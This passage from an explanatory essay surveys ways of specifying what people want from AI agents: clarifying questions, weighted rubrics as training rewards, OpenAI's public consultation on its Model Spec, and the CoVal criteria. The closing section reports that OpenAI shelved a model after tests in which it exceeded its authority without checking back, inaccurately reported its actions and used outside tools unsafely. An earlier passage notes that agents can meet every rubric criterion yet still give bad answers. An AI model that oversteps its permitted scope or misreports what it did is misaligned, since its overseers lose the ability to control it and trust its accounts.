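These summaries gave less detail than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that even vague problem reports by real users contained more error messages, pieces of code and other specifics. The simulated user was also probably more patient and better informed than a person would be. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some SWE-bench problems in training, and a model that remembers a problem can fill in the missing details from memory. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide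 to current agents. Still, agents that were told to do a task and allowed to ask questions did not reliably ask them.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to train the skill directly. It measures how much each type of information helps an agent finish a software task, considers which questions a user can answer, and builds the training objective from both. This should reduce useless questions. But the paper defines a useful question as one that helps the agent complete the task, so a preference that no test checks might still go unmentioned.

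### Written criteria as rewards

Answering questions for every task soon becomes tiresome. Much of what people want doesn't change between tasks, so they can write it down once as standing instructions. One form of these instructions is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A second language model, acting as a judge, decided which ones an answer met, and the reward was

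(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An essential criterion had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A fourth type, for common mistakes to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. A short rubric would score the kitchen routes as follows.

| Route | Essential: cup in the sink | Important: rug untouched | Optional: at most six steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
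| A | Yes | No | Yes | 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | 1.7 / 2 = 0.85 |

B comes first, as it should, but D moves from last place to second. Swapping the weights of the last two criteria would put D back at the bottom. A and C would still tie, because a yes-or-no criterion doesn't count rug tiles. The respondent would probably approve all three criteria because each looks sensible, so she might not notice that together they rank the routes wrongly.

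Gunjal and colleagues had the same trouble with fixed weights, which they describe as brittle and hard to tune. They got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This means no one has to choose weights, but it also hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

In one experiment, the model was trained on 3,500 medical prompts and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

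| What the training used | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |

Criteria added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A model that could read a reference answer wrote criteria about as useful as those written by people. So an expert may not need to list the qualities of a good answer if a model can work them out from a good example. The risk is that the model's list will include accidental features of the example, just as a classifier may learn that success requires daylight.

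HealthBench grades answers by criteria, which favours models trained on criteria. Training on criteria beat training with a judge's mark alone by up to 31% on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on multiple-choice science questions, a more neutral test. A single generic list of criteria for all questions, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than a separate list for each question.

An agent trained against a fixed list may also find answers that meet every criterion but are bad in a way the list doesn't mention. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore extends the list during training. At each step, a language model compares an answer from the current agent with one from another model, turns the differences into new criteria and removes duplicates. If the kitchen robot began throwing the cup into the sink from across the room, comparing this with an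 ordinary delivery could add the criterion "puts the cup down gently". A language model still decides which differences matter, unless a person checks its additions.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and the combination worked better than either alone. Another system uses rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

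### Asking the public about standing instructions

When a model has hundreds of millions of users, its standing instructions affect people who had no part in writing them. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the *Model Spec*, a long document of values and explicit rules for how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people for their views. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

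OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec or to propose rules for it. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices in writing, rated some ready-made criteria and could add their own. OpenAI then used the responses as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
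2. The researchers looked for prompts on which the participants and the model disagreed.
3. For these, either a language model or a researcher proposed a change to the Model Spec.
4. A program kept the language model's proposals if they brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. For the researcher's proposals, a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.
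5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the document, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret it differently.

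The third step is the hardest to justify. If the kitchen respondent ranks B over A, both "never touch the rug" and "go round the rug if it takes only two more steps" would explain her choice. Her written reason might help to decide between them, though people rarely mention how far a rule should extend. The obvious check is to show participants the proposed rule, which OpenAI acknowledges it didn't do. Participants also judged each prompt by itself, without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. OpenAI's staff considered such risks in their review, and the company decided how to use the evidence from participants.

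The criteria in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reveal more about people's reasons than the rankings do. The researchers published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). Some criteria for the same prompt contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the answer should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and explain the Islamic context under another. The researchers therefore also made a shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use, but it favours the majority's views.

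To score an answer with the full list, they add up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 5 from 16 people therefore has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. They then divide the total by the highest total an answer could achieve.

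They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order for the full list and 76% for the short one. This gap is unsurprising, because participants disagreed with each other and a single score can't match all of their preferences. Training with such scores as a reward would therefore fit the crowd's average preferences noticeably better than those of many individual participants.

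Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, divide this kind of work into eliciting people's values, reconciling them and training a model on the result. A longer questionnaire would help only with eliciting values. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, propose a framework for basing a model's written principles on people's reasons and values as well as their preferences. The two criteria about Senegal would still conflict, and someone would have to choose between them or let users choose.

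### Limits that nobody states

Neither a sentence nor a list of criteria can cover everything an agent must not do. For example, "Take the cup to the sink" doesn't settle whether a robot may move chairs that block its way. Partly because of this problem, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended in tests to exceed its authority without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, although it had become better at finishing its tasks. Both accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, and neither gives figures for how often these behaviours occurred. Saachi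 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.
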